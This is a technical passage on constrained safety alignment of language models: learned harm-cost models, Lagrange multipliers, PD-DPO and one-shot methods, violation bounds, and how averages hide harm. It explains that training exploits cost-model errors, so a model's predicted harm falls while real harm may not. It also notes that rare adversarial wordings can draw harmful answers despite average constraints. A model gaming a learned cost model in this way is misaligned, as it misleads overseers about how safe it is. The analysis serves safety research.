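Tests on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks support the explanation. In most of them, the second policy increased the share of violating samples about tenfold. Yang and colleagues examined the estimation errors in four of the tasks and found them more concentrated around zero. Adding the second policy to the same method cut the mean cost from 0.61 to 0.09 on PointGoal and from 2.23 to 0.33 on Hopper. On PointPush the mean cost was still 0.44, so some violations remained. Because the limit is zero, these costs are themselves the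 violations and can't be divided by the limit.

Yang and colleagues intend FDPI for simulators, since deliberate violations would cause damage on a real robot. A finished policy is also harder to test when violations are rare, as the warehouse robot's collision rate showed.

### Average cost or largest excess

An average over tasks varies less by chance than a maximum. Suppose a method's true cost is exactly 25 in each of eight tasks, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation is then about 1.8 for the average and about 3.1 for the largest excess. Chance errors also push the largest excess upwards, as they do the measured violation of a single policy, and this effect grows with the number of tasks. A comparison between papers therefore needs the same tasks and similar numbers of test runs.

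Average costs also allow comparison with earlier work, because most papers already report them. They are a reasonable summary for a researcher who wants to know whether a change to a training method usually helps.

The maximum is more useful to someone who has to rely on the method in a particular task. A humanoid robot with a cost of 285.78 does not become safer when the same method trains a cautious PointCircle robot. If an engineer can train several policies and test each one, the relevant number is the violation of the policy she keeps, measured on new test runs. If authors publish the mean cost for every task and seed, both kinds of reader can calculate the measure they need.

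## Language models trained under learned safety costs

A physics simulator can count every collision, but people have to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Developers therefore train a separate model to predict those judgements and use its predictions as the cost. If the predictions are wrong, the language model can keep its predicted cost within the limit and still cause more harm than the limit allows.

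### Prompts as states and answers as actions

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so it is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. A run ends after one answer, so there is no discounting.

A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model $c(x,y)$ scores how harmful it is. Both usually learn from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the more helpful one, and separately the more harmful one. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

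$$\Pr(y \text{ judged more harmful than } y') = \sigma\big(c(x,y) - c(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have costs of 2 and 1, annotators pick the first as more harmful 73% of the time. Training fits the cost function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a limit on the cost needs a zero point from another source. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also ask annotators whether a single answer is unsafe, and assume that they say yes with probability $\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the answer's cost. A mean cost of zero is therefore a weak requirement, because half of the annotators would call an answer with a cost of 0 unsafe, compared with about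 5% at a cost of −3.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the average safety score to exceed the starting model's by a fixed amount. This constraint doesn't depend on the zero point, but it also doesn't measure how harmful the starting model was.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

With $m$ cost models and limits $\tau_j$, the problem is

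$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_j(x,y)] \le \tau_j \;\text{ for all } j.$$

The averages are over prompts from a fixed distribution and the model's own answers to them. The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and is zero when the two models agree. The penalty keeps the answers close to those of the starting model, where the learned scores are more likely to be accurate.

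If the policy could be any distribution, the best one for given multipliers $\lambda_j$ would be

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y) - \textstyle\sum_j \lambda_j c_j(x,y)\big)\Big).$$

This policy is unique, so an ideal learner doesn't need to mix several policies as the bank's program did. Finite multipliers can make a harmful answer rare, but its probability stays positive if the starting model could give that answer.

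*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and two possible answers. The first answer has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so the model may give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives it 30% of the time.

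With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives the first answer a share of exactly 30% when the multiplier is 1. At a multiplier of 0.9, the share rises to 76% and the shortfall is 0.46. At 1.1, the share falls to 5%. When $\beta$ is small, slight oscillations in the multiplier can therefore swing the model between unsafe and overcautious behaviour.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF, a 2024 method by Dai and colleagues, updates the language model and the multiplier together. Huang and colleagues proposed a one-shot alternative in the same year, which finds the multipliers first and trains the language model once. Let $h_j$ be the safety score on property $j$ minus its required level. The multipliers minimise

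$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r + \textstyle\sum_j \lambda_j h_j\big)\Big).$$

This function is convex, and its slope in $\lambda_j$ equals the average of $h_j$ under the policy $\pi_\lambda$. Every constraint with a positive multiplier is therefore met exactly at the minimum. The program can score the starting model's answers once, estimate $D$ from the scores, and reuse them for other thresholds. Ordinary training with the reward $r + \sum_j \lambda_j h_j$ then produces the final model.

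The estimate can depend on very few answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose combined score is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. The method also relies on the trained network matching the formula, and it doesn't adjust the multipliers if the network doesn't match.

### Training on two sets of comparisons

The method of Du and colleagues, PD-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward alone, the formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward:

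$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x).$$

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The program can therefore substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and train the language model directly to fit the annotators' choices.

In the first stage, PD-DPO does this with the helpfulness comparisons and obtains $\pi_r$. The second stage is harder, because no annotator has compared answers by the combined score $r - \lambda c$. Du and colleagues solve the formula for the cost instead. After the starting model cancels, their expression becomes

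$$c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + (\text{a term that depends only on } x).$$

The program trains $\pi$ so that these implied costs fit the harm comparisons. Compared with the helpful model, the resulting model gives less probability to more harmful answers. Suppose the helpful model gives two answers equal probability, and one has a cost 0.1 higher. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting model gives the more harmful answer $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times the probability of the other.

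The second stage runs for $K$ rounds:

1. The program trains a model $\pi_k$ for the current multiplier $\lambda_k$.
2. It draws $N$ answers from $\pi_k$ and asks annotators $M$ times about each one whether it is unsafe. It converts the fraction of "unsafe" labels into a cost with the inverse of $\sigma$, and averages these costs.
3. It raises the multiplier if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise, keeping it between 0 and a cap of $2\rho$.

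The objective lost by switching from the best compliant policy to a safe one, divided by the safe policy's margin, is the ratio that bounded the multipliers in fair classification. The designer must know an upper bound $\rho$ on this ratio. Du and colleagues suggest that a model that refuses harmful questions could be the safe policy.

PD-DPO keeps two trained models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. However, step 2 can require many labels per answer to measure its cost, because only about one annotator in 150 would call an answer with a cost of −5 unsafe.

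### The violation bound and data coverage

PD-DPO returns a mixture of its $K$ models. If the multiplier starts at its cap, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mixture's mean cost exceeds the limit by at most a constant times

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt K} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{N}} + W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|X||Y|NK/\delta)}{M}} + \alpha_c\,\mathrm{cov}_c + \frac{\alpha_r}{\rho}\,\mathrm{cov}_r.$$

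Costs lie between $-C$ and $C$, and $W$ depends on $C$. There are $|X|$ possible prompts and $|Y|$ possible answers. The first three terms come from the finite numbers of rounds, answers and labels.

The last two terms measure how poorly the harm and helpfulness comparisons cover the answers that the trained models and the best compliant policy give. An answer that never appears in the data contributes $1/\sqrt\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a parameter of the analysis, no matter how many other answers the annotators compared. For example, if the harm comparisons contain no medical questions, adding more comparisons about insults won't reduce the error on medical answers.

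Du and colleagues state that the violation bound can approach zero with enough data and coverage. With a fixed $\gamma$, the bound as written does not. If annotators compare the same two answers $n$ times, the term for either answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2n+\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)},$$

and the second part stays the same as $n$ grows. It reflects the common level of the two costs, which comparisons can't reveal. A bound written in terms of differences between answers would probably avoid this, since the trained policy depends only on those differences.

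The coefficients $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are also very large. $\alpha_c$ contains the factor $e^C + e^{-C} + 2$, which is about 485 million when $C = 20$. If two costs are far apart, nearly every annotator picks the same answer, so the comparisons reveal little about the size of the difference. Both coefficients grow with the square root of $|X||Y|$, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The theorem can't certify a real language model, although it does show which data matter.

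A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training and favours answers that the data cover poorly. This removes the coverage terms, but annotators must read answers from a model that may still be unsafe.

### A guarantee for the final model

Because a company normally deploys one language model, Li, Ju and Shroff prove a guarantee for the last iterate of training, with any number of constraints. Their method corrects each update with a prediction of the next one. In the experiments, the multiplier's update uses $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current excess cost. If the excess falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, which slows the multiplier's rise before it overshoots.

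For a policy that can be any distribution, the final policy's KL distance from the best compliant policy shrinks by a constant factor per round. This also bounds the largest violation. If all safety scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, gives

$$\mathrm{Viol}(\pi) \le R\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)\big]}.$$

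With $R = 1$ and an average KL divergence of 0.0002, no constraint is missed by more than 0.02.

A neural network policy converges only to a neighbourhood of the best policy. Errors in each update can accumulate by a factor of up to $2/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the shrinkage factor per round, so the factor can reach 200 when $\kappa = 0.99$. The experiments use one safety cost and step sizes that Li and colleagues made large so that the standard method would be unstable. Under those conditions, their method met the constraint and the standard one ended with worse safety, but the experiments don't show how the two compare when both are well tuned.

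### Measured violations

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-shot method by measuring the trained model's own answers after each round and adjusting the multipliers. The guarantee is in the infinity norm and, like those for other single networks, weakens with the square root of the network's approximation error. The multi-shot version starts from the one-shot multiplier and trains for the same number of epochs, but takes about 150 additional minutes to generate and score answers.

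They tested both versions on a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows the required and achieved improvements in the mean safety score and the resulting shortfalls.

| Required | Multi-shot | Shortfall | One-shot | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 6.15 | 0 | 5.23 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 7.14 | 0 | 6.50 | 0.51 |
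| 8 | 8.73 | 0 | 9.29 | 0 |
| 9 | 11.42 | 0 | 9.57 | 0 |

The multi-shot results for requirements of 3 and 4 are identical, including their confidence intervals, so one of them may be a copying error and the shortfall of 0.53 may not be real. The intervals also don't rule out small violations. For a requirement of 7, the 95% interval runs from 6.44 to 7.84.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues required improvements in both harmlessness and humour, and tested 14 pairs of thresholds. The largest violation was zero for seven pairs and below 0.04 for four more, which is within the statistical uncertainty. For the other three, it was 0.078, 0.161 and 0.256.

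In the worst case, the thresholds were 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour, and the model missed both, achieving 0.180 and 0.944. The model trained for thresholds of 1 and 1 achieved 1.082 and 1.209, which would have satisfied both requirements. The network could therefore represent a compliant policy, but training for 0.3 and 1.2 failed to find one. The compliant model's helpfulness was slightly below the starting model's, while the non-compliant model's was 0.84 above it.

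The experiments of Du and colleagues are harder to interpret as measurements of constraint violation. Most of their runs keep the multiplier fixed, which leaves out the step that enforces the limit. An adaptive version updates the multiplier for 20 training steps. It uses one learned cost model for training and another for evaluation. The threshold was 1.495 and the evaluated cost was 3.05, but the difference is meaningful only if the two cost models share a scale.

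The evaluated cost was also very sensitive to the threshold, going from −2.47 to 5.63 when the threshold was raised from 1.4 to 1.6. In another table in the same paper, a fixed multiplier of 3 has a cost of −10.60 and a higher reward than the adaptive version at 1.495, although the text describes the adaptive version as an improvement over a fixed multiplier of 2. The two tables may come from different set-ups.

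### Why optimisation increases the cost model's error

If the measured shortfall is 0.01 and the cost model's error is at most 0.05, the true shortfall can be as large as 0.06, by the inequality for measurement error. The 0.05 must bound the error on the trained model's own answers, where a cost model can be wrong even if it is accurate on its training comparisons.

Training tends to increase this error because it favours answers with a low predicted cost, including harmful answers that the cost model underestimates. Suppose the prediction errors on the starting model's answers average zero, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and are independent of the true costs and rewards. The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{error}/\beta}$, which shifts the mean error to

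$$-\frac{\lambda s^2}{\beta}.$$

With $s = 0.05$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is −0.05. A cost model that was right on average before training underestimates the mean cost by 0.05 afterward. Lowering the limit by 0.05 would not fully correct the error, because a stricter limit needs a larger multiplier, which increases the error. At $\lambda = 2.5$, it would be 0.0625.

Huang and colleagues note that optimising an inaccurate reward model often makes results worse by the true standard, and the same reasoning applies to costs. The newer experiments don't measure how much the error grows. Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, report average scores from the same learned models that guided training, so those scores can't show the models' errors.

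Du and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the models it rated as safer tended to be rated as more helpful too. They suspect that GPT-4 rates safer answers to questions about sensitive subjects as more helpful. This shows that the result depends on the judge, but not whether the cost model got worse during training. Testing that would require annotators to label the language model's own answers at several points in training. In theory, PD-DPO requires such labels, but the experiments replaced them with a cost model because human feedback is expensive.

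### Harms that an average over prompts hides

Many methods still limit a single average cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, puts one threshold on the expected harmfulness cost. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −1. The mean is −0.79, so the model meets a limit of zero, although annotators would almost certainly call the worst answers unsafe. If the model gave a million answers a day, 10,000 of them would be this severe. Zhang and colleagues' multi-shot model had fewer answers with safety scores below −20 than their one-shot model, but its mean doesn't show how many remained.

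A limit on the probability of an unsafe answer avoids this offsetting, since a probability can't be negative. It still averages over prompts. If the overall rate of unsafe answers is at most $\tau + \epsilon$ and a group makes up a share $q$ of all prompts, the rate within the group is at most

$$\frac{\tau + \epsilon}{q},$$

because the group alone contributes $q$ times its own rate to the total. With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.002$, up to 24% of the answers to a group with a 5% share could be unsafe. For a group with a share of 1.2% or less, the limit guarantees nothing.

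Adversarial prompts are an extreme case. A wording that tricks the model may make up a negligible share of the training prompts, so the model could give a harmful answer to it every time and still satisfy the safety constraint. Once attackers discover the wording, they can use it repeatedly. This changes the prompt distribution, so the old bound no longer applies.

Researchers have proposed constraints stricter than a limit on average cost. Du and colleagues begin with a cost limit on every possible answer, but relax it to a limit on the average because the original is hard to enforce with neural networks. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) puts a constraint on each training example, and allows violations at a penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other replacements for the average. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee with high confidence,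 and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

### One constraint per harm category or prompt group

A designer can also keep averages and use more of them. In a made-up example, at most 2% of answers may be unsafe.

| Prompts | Share | Unsafe answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Medical questions | 15% | 2% | 0 |
| Questions about self-harm | 5% | 20% | 0.18 |
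| All prompts | 100% | 1.7% | 0 |

The largest violation is zero with a single constraint but 0.18 with one constraint per group, and the designer can see which group it comes from. Each group also has its own multiplier, so training can make the model more careful about self-harm without making it refuse general questions. The designer can add a group of known attacks in the same way, but it won't cover undiscovered ones.

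Harm categories give each type of harm its own cost. With a single harm score, annotators have to decide whether a leaked home address is worse than a racist joke, and a reduction in one can hide an increase in the other. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) scores answers between 0 and 1 on properties such as safety, faithfulness and privacy. As with the warehouse robot's requirements, scoring properties on the same range doesn't make equal shortfalls equally serious. According to *Every Sample Counts*, earlier work has used several costs, and categories of unsafe content, as separate constraints.

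Each added category needs its own labels. In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, annotators compare every pair of answers once for each safety property. The training set that Du and colleagues use has about 27,000 pairs, so ten categories would require about 270,000 judgements. Many of these would be uninformative, such as comparing two recipes on privacy. Dividing a fixed number of judgements equally among ten categories increases the sampling error in each cost model by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2. The measurement-error inequality uses the largest error over all constraints, so one poorly trained cost model weakens the bound.

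Testing also requires more labelled answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 15,000 to show with 95% confidence that one true unsafe-answer rate is less than 0.01 above the measured rate. Ten harm categories in each of three prompt groups give 30 rates, and by the union bound, showing this for all 30 at once with the same confidence takes about 32,000 answers per group. Annotators must check every answer for all ten harms, giving about 960,000 labels. If the self-harm group makes up 5% of ordinary prompts, collecting its 32,000 answers by random sampling would take about 640,000 prompts, so the designer would have to sample from that group directly.
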